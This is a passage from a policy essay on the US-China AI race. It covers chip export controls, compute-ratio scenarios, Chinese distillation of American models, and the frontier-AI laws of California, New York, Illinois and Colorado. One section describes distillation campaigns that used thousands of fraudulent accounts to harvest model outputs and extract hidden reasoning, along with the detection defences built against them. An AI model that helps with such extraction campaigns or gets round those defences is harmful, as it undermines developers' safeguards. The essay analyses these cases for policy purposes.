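IFP's 2025 report also estimated how much computing power each country would add in 2026 under different export policies. It projected that American companies would produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, with three-quarters going to American users, and that Chinese companies would produce the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports and no smuggling, America would therefore add about 31 times as much computing power as China. If smugglers took 4 per cent of American chips to China, it would gain the equivalent of about 276,000 more B300s, which exceeds its domestic production, and the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12.

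The remaining scenarios involve the B30A, a cut-down chip that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. It would have half the performance of a B300 at about half the price, so two would provide similar computing power for about the same money. The last column converts each ratio into a lead in months, at 3.25 months per doubling. This is the lead that compute would give if the ratio lasted for years and came to hold for the two countries' total stocks of chips.

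| Scenario for 2026 | American advantage in new compute | Lead if the ratio lasted |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31-fold | 16 months |
| No exports, 4 per cent smuggled | 11- to 12-fold | About 11 months |
| Limited B30A sales | 4-fold | 6.5 months |
| Larger B30A sales, as rounded by Astral Codex Ten | About 2-fold | About 3 months |
| Large sales by all American chip companies | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 | China ahead by two weeks |

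Astral Codex Ten rounds the American advantage in computing power in the smuggling case to tenfold. Reducing it to about twofold would shorten the American lead by roughly eight months, more than any restraint on American developers except a long halt. The scenarios don't vary how much computing power Chinese companies rent, and the large legal sales never happened. But the scenarios show why a small leak of chips matters so much while China makes few of its own.

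Some opponents of regulation are inconsistent about export controls. Sacks warned that "every month counts" in the race with China, yet he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. If he thinks having China run on American technology is worth losing months in that race, he needs to show why.

### The case against the controls

Critics say export controls push China to build the industry that America wants to hold back. Ron Wright, the co-founder of a coalition of AI businesses, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that China sped up its drive for self-sufficiency after 2022, and that Huawei's chips are improving quickly. In Pak (2026), *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, the economist Haishi Li says the controls slow Chinese AI companies but give Chinese chipmakers the whole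 home market.

The November rule has already moved some spending to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 but may now shift up to half of that to them, according to a Reuters story relayed by Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

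IFP replies that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, in large part because the controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can make. More orders wouldn't quickly get China an EUV machine or fix the problems with CXMT's memory. Beijing also creates demand for domestic chips whether or not American ones are available, as it did when it held back the H200. This is convincing for the next year or two. Over a decade, though, steady revenue will help Chinese companies pay for research and learn from experience, so the critics have a stronger case about the 2030s.

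Another objection is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive. An analyst quoted by DW says chip curbs forced them to be "more creative and efficient". Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied software projects related to language models. Around major American policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among projects associated with China, compared with 0.012 among those associated with America. After the 2022 controls, China's researchers also put more emphasis on methods that save computing power.

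This association may have other causes, since Chinese policy was already promoting open-source software before the controls. New methods also spread to American developers, who can run them on far more chips. In the formula, an efficiency gain that both sides share leaves the lead unchanged. Alexander finds no good evidence that Chinese models use computing power more efficiently than American ones. He also asks why people who think scarcity strengthens China don't want strict safety rules at home, which by the same reasoning would strengthen American developers.

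American companies also lose customers because of the controls. Wright argues that foreign sales pay for the next generation of chips, and that countries which build on Chinese technology will be hard to win back. His coalition represents businesses that would gain from those sales, but his second argument is reasonable, because a developer who has learned Huawei's software has less reason to return to Nvidia's. His argument about revenue is less persuasive while chips are scarce. Amazon has said it won't have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, so American companies can buy most of the chips that China does not.

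AI Frontiers proposes a compromise in which America would allow exports but tie the quality of the chips to what China can make for itself, to keep a fixed advantage in compute. By the formula, a fixed ratio means a fixed lead in months, and American companies would keep some of the market. Choosing the ratio and sticking to it would be difficult because officials would have to estimate China's production, and experts disagree widely about it. Forecasts of Huawei's output for 2026 ranged from the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s.

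### When China could make enough chips

Some forecasts suggest that China could meet much of its own demand for chips within a few years. CEPA's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* cites an estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for computing power by 2028, and reports that a state-backed company has begun producing advanced DUV lithography equipment. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

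Meeting half of demand is much easier than matching the best American chips. Weak chips can run models that answer everyday questions, while training a frontier model takes a large cluster that runs reliably for long periods. According to Hindustan Times, China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips, and the chips Huawei has planned through 2029 will still trail Nvidia's. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its controls badly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to key equipment and components. Alexander also expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s.

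All of this assumes that America keeps its own supply of chips. TSMC's most important factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, and a war or blockade could cut off most of the chips the American lead depends on.

These dates matter because the argument that America can accept some restraint and stay ahead relies heavily on its advantage in chips. If that advantage shrank from 16-fold to fourfold, America's lead from compute would fall from 13 months to 6.5, and distillation might close the rest. A slowdown of several months that looks safe in 2027 could therefore put China ahead in 2035.

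How much weight the critics' case deserves also depends on timing. If controls widen the American lead now but make China self-sufficient in chips sooner, they are worthwhile for someone who expects AI to take over AI research within two or three years. Someone who expects that in the late 2030s has more reason to worry that controls will build up Huawei, and less reason to count on them to offset the effects of restraining American companies.

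## How much Chinese progress depends on American models

IFP estimates that China's chip shortage should put its developers about 13 months behind the American frontier, but their best models trail by only six or seven. A likely reason is fast-following, or using fewer resources to progress by staying close behind a leader. ChinaTalk compares it to a cyclist riding behind another to face less wind. Premise C is that China would keep its pace if America slowed. If fast-following explains most of the difference between the expected and actual lag, China might be unable to keep its pace, even if Beijing wanted to.

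### Why copying is cheaper than discovery

American developers at the frontier have no stronger model to imitate, so they teach the hardest skills through reinforcement learning (RL). They give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. The model tries many times, and training adjusts its weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

Much of the compute used for reinforcement learning goes to failed attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. Its developer pays for all 1,000 to get one success. Once the model has learned the skill, a competitor can ask it the same question and pay for one answer. That answer also shows each step, whereas a pass-or-fail grade shows only whether the whole attempt succeeded. Cheung identifies step-by-step reasoning as the most expensive capability to build, so copying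 it saves the most.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways a developer can use an American model's answers to train its own model. The American model can write new training material, supply its reasoning as worked examples, remove errors from the developer's existing data, or grade the new model's answers during training. Any capable program can grade a sum, but judging whether someone has correctly translated a large piece of software into another programming language takes a very good model.

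### Methods, training environments and theft

Followers also learn from what American developers publish or accidentally reveal. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) points out that a valuable trade secret may be only a sentence or two long, and that researchers take such secrets with them when they change jobs. Helen Toner leads the research centre CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Even without a leak, a new model can show competitors that an approach works, as OpenAI's o1 did. Epoch AI gives an example from biology, where a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

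Learning about American methods probably helps Chinese developers narrow the gap less than distillation does. They still have to work out the details and then train a model, which may take three months, and the American developers keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy a known method. American developers also read what DeepSeek publishes, so methods spread in both directions.

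Developers that wait also pay less for training material such as reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way of checking the results. Frontier developers pay a premium for the newest environments, and months later the sellers often offer them more widely for far less. China has little industry of its own producing them. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, writes in Interconnected that one team had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor. If American developers ordered fewer new environments, followers would eventually have fewer to buy.

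Theft could transfer much more at once, because anyone who copied the weights of a leading model, which probably fill several terabytes, would have the whole model without training it. IFP says American companies cannot currently prevent such theft by well-resourced, state-backed attackers. Toner describes smaller cases. An attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In January 2026, a jury found the former Google employee Linwei Ding guilty of taking confidential files, many about chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from the training-data supplier Mercor. None of these cases is evidence that a Chinese developer has obtained an American frontier model.

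Chinese developers also build on one another's models. According to one explanation reported in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, they move quickly because DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others improve it with their own post-training. CNAS adds that once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, the rest can distil from that company. A single successful distillation campaign can therefore help many developers, including some that have never used an American model.

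### What the experiments suggest

Hindustan Times describes a study, published in July, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This is good evidence that distillation works, but the model that wrote the examples was Chinese and far stronger than the one trained on them, and mathematical answers are unusually easy to check. A large Chinese model learning from a slightly better American one might gain much less.

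Epoch AI examined Alibaba's Qwen models of various sizes that were trained with DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. A student with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. IFP concludes from this pattern that chip controls also limit distillation, because a developer that cannot train large models gets less out of a large teacher.

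Without distillation, the Qwen students would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to get the same score on a test of graduate-level science, and at least a hundred times as much on another mathematics test. This large difference suggests that a single test is a poor guide, and Epoch AI also considered results across several. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, although distillation was only part of the method. Epoch AI guesses that distillation is equivalent to having several times as much compute, but less than ten times as much.

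IFP estimated the effect in months, calibrating it with evidence such as the R1 experiments. According to ChinaTalk, IFP concluded that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, 6.5 months is two doublings, so IFP in effect assumes that distillation quadruples China's compute. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of "several times", but both estimates rely on the same few experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

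Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the present gap at three to six months, so by his estimate it could grow to just under six to 12 months. ChinaTalk counts cheaper environments, theft and leaked methods as well as distillation, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow America at all.

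These estimates are sensitive to how much compute China has. In August 2026 IFP estimated that America had a tenfold compute advantage and a lead of about eight months, and cited an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. But at 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold advantage would produce a lead of only about 11 months, so distillation would account for less than three months of lost lead. The 13-month estimate rests on a 16-fold advantage among leading developers, while the tenfold figure compares countries, so both may be right. It seems plausible that distillation recovers anywhere from about three months, if it only doubles China's effective compute, to more than eight, if it multiplies it by six.

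### What the disclosures show

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, between late April and early June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). By September, Anthropic had reported that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk puts Alibaba's campaign alone at 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks, and says Xiaomi gathered its customers' coding sessions.

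In a joint report that month, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further. They named six Chinese developers and called distillation "the core" of the developers' strategy rather than a supplement, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the February exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The worked examples used to train R1 contained about 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that each company's share would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude", but it divides the total evenly, whereas SCSP lists more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax and only about 150,000 for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they contained between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset.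 The February disclosure therefore suggests that MiniMax relied heavily on Claude, but it provides little evidence about DeepSeek, which may have used other American models or escaped notice.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue that distillation undermines export controls it favours. Fortune (2026) also notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai describes the American campaign as an attempt to keep competition in AI aligned with American interests. None of this makes the companies' numbers wrong, but SCSP cautions that they are allegations nobody has independently verified.

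Even accurate counts would not measure how much Chinese models gained from copying. To measure that directly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model. The indirect evidence is ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles. Copying would produce that pattern, but a company with little money might also produce it by concentrating on the skills that sell. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, but they could have learned to do so from chatbot answers that people posted online.

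CNAS argues persuasively that distillation helps Chinese companies, since well-run companies in a fierce market wouldn't go to so much trouble for nothing. But distillation is cheap compared with large-scale RL, so it could be well worth the money even if it saves a company two months rather than six.

### What Chinese developers could do without it

Chinese developers also do original work. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported by Fortune (2025), concluded that DeepSeek's innovations were real and that some were "genuinely new", while American developers had found others independently. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up. According to ChinaTalk, China has produced important innovations, but far fewer than the United States.

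*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone at Zyphra, an AI developer that itself uses distillation, gives the most detailed technical reasons to doubt how much Chinese progress depends on American models. It argues that copied answers mostly prepare a model for reinforcement learning (RL), and that the big gains come afterwards, when the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed with R1 that RL can work without worked examples, though less efficiently. American companies pay human experts to write solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same, but they prefer to copy because it is cheaper and easier.

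Lambert takes a middle view. He thinks the amount of data MiniMax may have taken could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that a developer still needs to do its own large-scale RL. American models can help with that stage too, by grading answers, and Anthropic says some campaigns also collected practice tasks. A better-prepared model also solves more of its practice tasks from the start, so the developer gets more out of each chip. Chinese progress would probably continue without distillation, as the Zyphra essay argues, but if the alternatives are slower or more expensive, companies that are already short of chips would progress more slowly for a while.

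Xu expects the setback to be temporary. He sees distillation as a shortcut for independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which lack good data, and thinks laboratories inside large technology companies need it much less. In mid-2026 Anthropic had accused only independents of distillation, but it has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi, so the distinction now looks weaker. His stronger argument is that demand would create a Chinese data industry, which would be far easier to build than a Chinese EUV machine.

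In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation, because copying could keep closing the gap with the leaders but would make it hard to overtake them. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind, according to Hindustan Times, which relies on a Chinese blog's paraphrase. Though rough, this is some of the best evidence that distillation matters, since Zhang had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much his own policy was setting the company back. ByteDance can wait to catch up because it earns money from other businesses, but waiting would be harder for Moonshot and Z.ai.

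### What happens if the defences work

American developers began hiding their models' reasoning well before the latest disclosures. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their protections in autumn 2026. Both now hide the full reasoning and use software that flags attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests, even when Claude refuses them.

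Anthropic announced on 12 October that these measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, with fewer than one false alarm per 1,000, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Protection may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

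Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. Experts dispute how long the defences will last, and the company expects attackers to find ways round them. Even if Chinese companies' 180 million messages fell by 90 per cent, 18 million would remain, more than the total that caused alarm in February. Still, the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, which people familiar with the company blame partly on better blocking, suggests that the defences have had some effect. If the American lead grows over the next year, this may be partly because copying has become harder, but the November chip rule came so soon afterwards that the two effects will be difficult to separate.

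Premise C depends on how far behind China would be on its own. Suppose that Chinese models are 6.5 months behind with copying, that China's independent research is 13 months behind, and that this research advances at the normal American speed. If America stopped completely, Chinese developers could reach the American level by copying, but they could pass it only once their own research caught up, which would take 13 months. On these assumptions, a halt would be safe for about twice as long as the 6.5-month gap implies. If distillation shortens China's lag by only three months, Chinese developers would overtake after nine or ten months.

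If the defences stopped all copying, Chinese progress would no longer depend on American progress, so premise C would become true. But the measured American lead would grow towards 13 months as new American models appeared that China could not copy, and if America stopped advancing, China would still need 13 months to overtake it. In this simple case, ending the dependence wouldn't make an American slowdown any riskier.

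Chinese developers might respond by getting better at original research, which would shorten the 13 months. Zhang is already betting on original research at ByteDance. Xu has suggested that if America wants to keep a competitor behind, it might do better to let some distillation continue, though he also thinks talented Chinese researchers could overtake American developers either way. How quickly a company like ByteDance improves once it stops copying therefore matters to anyone who wants both tight defences and a long American slowdown.

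## What domestic regulation costs American developers and users

A year-long halt is far more than any American government has demanded of AI developers. The laws that states had passed by late 2026 mostly require the largest companies to write down how they manage extreme dangers, follow what they wrote, and report on it to officials and the public. Premise D, that restraint would set America back by more than its lead, has to be tested separately for rules like these, because they would probably delay developers by days or weeks rather than months.

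### What the laws require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, became the template for the others. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. To count as catastrophic, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. These developers must follow their frameworks and publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release each new model, though the law does not let officials refuse a release. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the dangers from models they use internally.

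New York's legislature at first wanted much larger fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

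Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits. The auditors check whether a company has kept to its own published standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). They must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and the company must publish a redacted version of their report, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Another firm, Freeman Mathis & Gary, says the audits remain contentious among some industry groups.

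| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
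| Start | Enacted September 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

At the federal level, on 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed an order on testing AI models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", who then use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

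Trump had planned to sign a stricter version of the order in May but cancelled hours before the ceremony. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, he told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that David Sacks and other technology leaders had called Trump. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In this case, the argument about keeping America's lead over China shortened the release delay by at most 60 days, in a voluntary scheme.

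### An estimate of three days

Scott Alexander made the most concrete estimate of what such rules cost, on Astral Codex Ten. He started from the annual budgets of two testing non-profits, METR (about $5 million) and Apollo Research (about $15 million), and allowed $25 million for similar work at a large company, which would pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the testing would be at most 0.1 per cent of the total. People who had worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and devices that report a chip's location, which safety advocates would probably ask for next.

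If training costs 2 per cent more, a company with a fixed budget can train a slightly smaller model. America's tenfold advantage in compute becomes about 9.8-fold. At the rate of 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute, the loss is

3.25 × log₂(10 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.09 months,

or roughly three days. The size of the advantage drops out of this calculation, so the loss would be the same three days if America had 16 times China's compute or only twice as much. What matters is the percentage by which the rules raise costs and how much time each doubling is worth. The table repeats the arithmetic for higher costs, and for the slower rate of seven months per doubling that the top of Alexander's own range implies.

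| Rise in training costs | Lead lost at 3.25 months per doubling | Lead lost at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.4 days | 3 days |
| 2 per cent | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10 per cent | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 100 per cent | 3.25 months | 7 months |

Alexander's figure of 1 per cent is a guess by people he doesn't name, who may have favoured or disliked the rules. It also dates from 2025, before Illinois turned one of his two future demands into law. But the true figure would have to be five times higher for the loss to reach a week. He concedes that if it were ten times higher and legislators passed ten such rules, the total might tip a close race. The bottom row of the table shows why, since rules that doubled the cost of training would use up about half of a six-month lead, or all of it at the slower rate.

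### Costs that a percentage may miss

Delay can cost a developer far more than testing. If it holds a finished model for the government's 30 days, ten times as long as Alexander's three days, it loses sales and learns nothing from users. Its researchers can keep working, however, and Chinese developers can't distil a model that only officials have seen. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

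Testing delays add up if a developer has to wait for approval before starting its next model. A company that releases two models a year and loses a month to official testing on each would then fall two months further behind every year, and a six-month lead would be gone in three years. If it could start the next model during testing, every release would come a month late, but the delay wouldn't grow. None of the American rules makes developers wait for approval before starting the next model. A future law might, but its drafters could avoid most of the delay by letting research continue during the tests.

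In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a stricter rule than any of these laws. It would let the government block a frontier model that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to the developer's worldwide revenue. A company could face months of delay if the testers were slow or it had to retrain the model. Opponents of regulation have a better case against this power to block models than against a duty to publish, though much depends on how many testers the government hires and whether it sets them a deadline.

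Staff time is harder to estimate, but the laws limit it by building on what companies already do. California's legislators noted that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. A company can also make the required disclosures in its system card, the safety document that most large developers already publish with a new model. The laws therefore add only the work that a company would not have done anyway. For the same reason, they probably improve safety less than their supporters hope, at least until a company under commercial pressure wants to drop its voluntary promises.

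Liability under the three state laws is small compared with what these companies spend. A fine of $3 million is about 0.01 per cent of a $25 billion training run. Members of the public can't sue under the New York or Illinois law. California lets employees sue if a company punishes them for reporting a danger. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Because the laws can penalize a company for breaking promises in its framework, cautious lawyers may advise it to promise less.

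Sacks worries instead about the number of laws. At Davos in January 2026 he said America could lose the race if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states", according to Fortune (2026). A month earlier Trump had signed an order to weaken state rules on AI. So far, frontier developers face only modest conflict between state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts only three states with comprehensive frontier AI laws, and says their shared template has effectively become a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at another law firm, calls the result an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because the states use the same definitions but different agencies, deadlines and audit rules.

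A company can cope with these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere, reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring one auditor. Its compliance costs are then those of the strictest law rather than of all three. This approach would fail if one state required something another banned, or if dozens of states wrote their own definitions. A single federal standard would remove the problem, and all three laws allow for one in some form. But Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own, so Congress would have to match Illinois or override it.

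Small firms bear little of the burden. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year has to publish a short description of it and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The burden is greatest, relative to revenue, for a company earning just over $500 million. If it really had to spend Alexander's $25 million, that would be about 5 per cent of its revenue, but a tiny share of OpenAI's or Google's. The fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. California's law requires officials to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change its definitions.

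### Rules on users and the Colorado example

Alexander thinks regulating the people who use AI is the more harmful mistake, and he cites the Colorado AI Act of 2024. It would have required businesses, schools and hospitals that used AI in important decisions to assess each year whether their systems discriminated. They would also have had to notify the people affected by those decisions and let them appeal. He feared that small organisations would give up on AI rather than risk failing to comply, and that one big company with good lawyers would take over some markets.

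A rule like this works very differently from a tax on training. To use invented figures, a dental practice that would save $5,000 a year by having AI sort job applications will do without it if the yearly assessment costs $8,000. A hospital chain that saves $5 million will pay the same bill and keep using AI. Making the model 2 per cent better would not change the dental practice's decision, so a lead in compute can't make up for this kind of cost. If national power depends on how widely a country uses AI, many such decisions could matter more than gaining or losing a few days at the frontier.

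Colorado's law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, six weeks before the original was due to start. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, which was also visible in Washington and in the European Union's decision to postpone parts of its own AI Act. The new law drops the annual assessments and the general duty of care, but allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

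From January 2027, Colorado will require organisations to tell people before AI materially influences a decision about them in areas such as jobs, loans, insurance or health care. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the part AI played. The person can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to review the decision. These rules, which replace an earlier law, may not start on time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the original law, the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being, and xAI signalled in May 2026 that it would also ask the court to block the replacement.

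The original law never took effect, so nobody can measure how much it would have slowed the use of AI, and Alexander's fears remain untested. Its history also weakens the claim that too little regulation is easier to correct than too much. Colorado passed a burdensome law, heard the complaints and replaced it before anyone had to comply, although an attempt to amend it failed in 2025 and businesses spent two years unsure what they would have to do.

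Colorado's law also shows why it is misleading to treat "AI regulation" as one thing. California's SB 53 places no duties on a dentist or a school, while Colorado's original law did nothing to slow the training of a frontier model. A politician who worries about China's widespread use of AI in factories and hospitals has a reason to oppose rules like Colorado's, but little reason to oppose California's.

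### Customers abroad and the lesson of Kimi K3

American rules could also drive foreign customers to Chinese models. Sacks made this argument in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first in a web coding test. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and warned, "This is how you lose the AI race." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) says his post may have been a reply to Anthropic's proposal from the previous month, with Kimi K3 as an example of what happens while America builds "approval gates that Beijing will never walk through".

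Regulation can't explain much of Kimi K3's success, because American companies faced so little of it. New York's law had not taken effect. The governor of Illinois had signed SB 315 only ten days before, and its main duties would not apply for another 18 months. The federal order was voluntary, and California's law dealt mostly with paperwork. Sacks also criticised the guardrails that American companies had put on their own models, and accused Anthropic of making the country "less competitive", according to Fortune (2026), but those guardrails were largely the companies' own commercial and ethical choice. His argument is more reasonable as a warning about what approval gates might do in future.

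Customers had other reasons to like Kimi K3. It was roughly 40 per cent cheaper, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) says Chinese models offer about 90 per cent of an American model's capabilities for less money. If an American company charged $100 for work that Kimi K3 did for $60, and safety rules accounted for $2 of the $100, abolishing the rules would still leave Kimi K3 39 per cent cheaper. Sacks has some support, since Axios lists regulatory uncertainty, along with cost and control, among the reasons businesses are interested in open-weight models. But none of these sources measures how much that uncertainty matters.

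Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once it published Kimi K3's weights, companies with plenty of chips, some of them American, could run the model instead. Harvey, a legal software start-up, trained its own model on top of Kimi K3, as Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China* (2026) reports. Open weights thus let Chinese developers gain users abroad despite the chip shortage, but Moonshot earns little from a model that somebody else runs, and it can't switch that model off.

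People in Washington and Silicon Valley are debating whether American companies would win these customers by publishing their own weights (GZERO Media, 2026). The leading American companies keep their best models closed by choice. California's SB 53 doesn't forbid publishing weights, and its security clause covers only "unreleased" ones. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares open models to open-source software, which it says now supports most of the internet and has helped generations of American engineers. If Washington restricted open models at home, as some people proposed after Kimi K3, American developers would lose that route to foreign customers while Chinese developers kept it. That would hurt America's position abroad much more than SB 53 does, and Sacks is probably right on this point.

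A delay of 30 days is unlikely to drive many customers away. A bank in Jakarta that relies on an American model can keep using the old version for another month, and rebuilding its systems around a Chinese one would take longer than waiting. It has more reason to switch if it fears Washington might cut it off altogether. Foreign buyers probably care more about reliable access than about the date of the next release, so a rule with a firm deadline would drive away fewer of them than one that let officials decide case by case.

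State laws also cover foreign companies. New York's applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state, wherever the developer is based. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so if it trained a model with enough compute and sold access to it in New York, it would have to file the same reports as OpenAI. Enforcement would be difficult, particularly once the weights were public and other companies were running them. The laws also have little effect on either country's developers outside the United States. But within it, the common complaint that they bind only American developers is only partly true.

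### What China's own rules show

China is a counterexample to the claim that regulation makes a country fall behind in AI. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan 2026) argues that China had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. Beijing has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations since 2021, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, the labelling of AI-generated content and, more recently, psychological harm to users and job losses.

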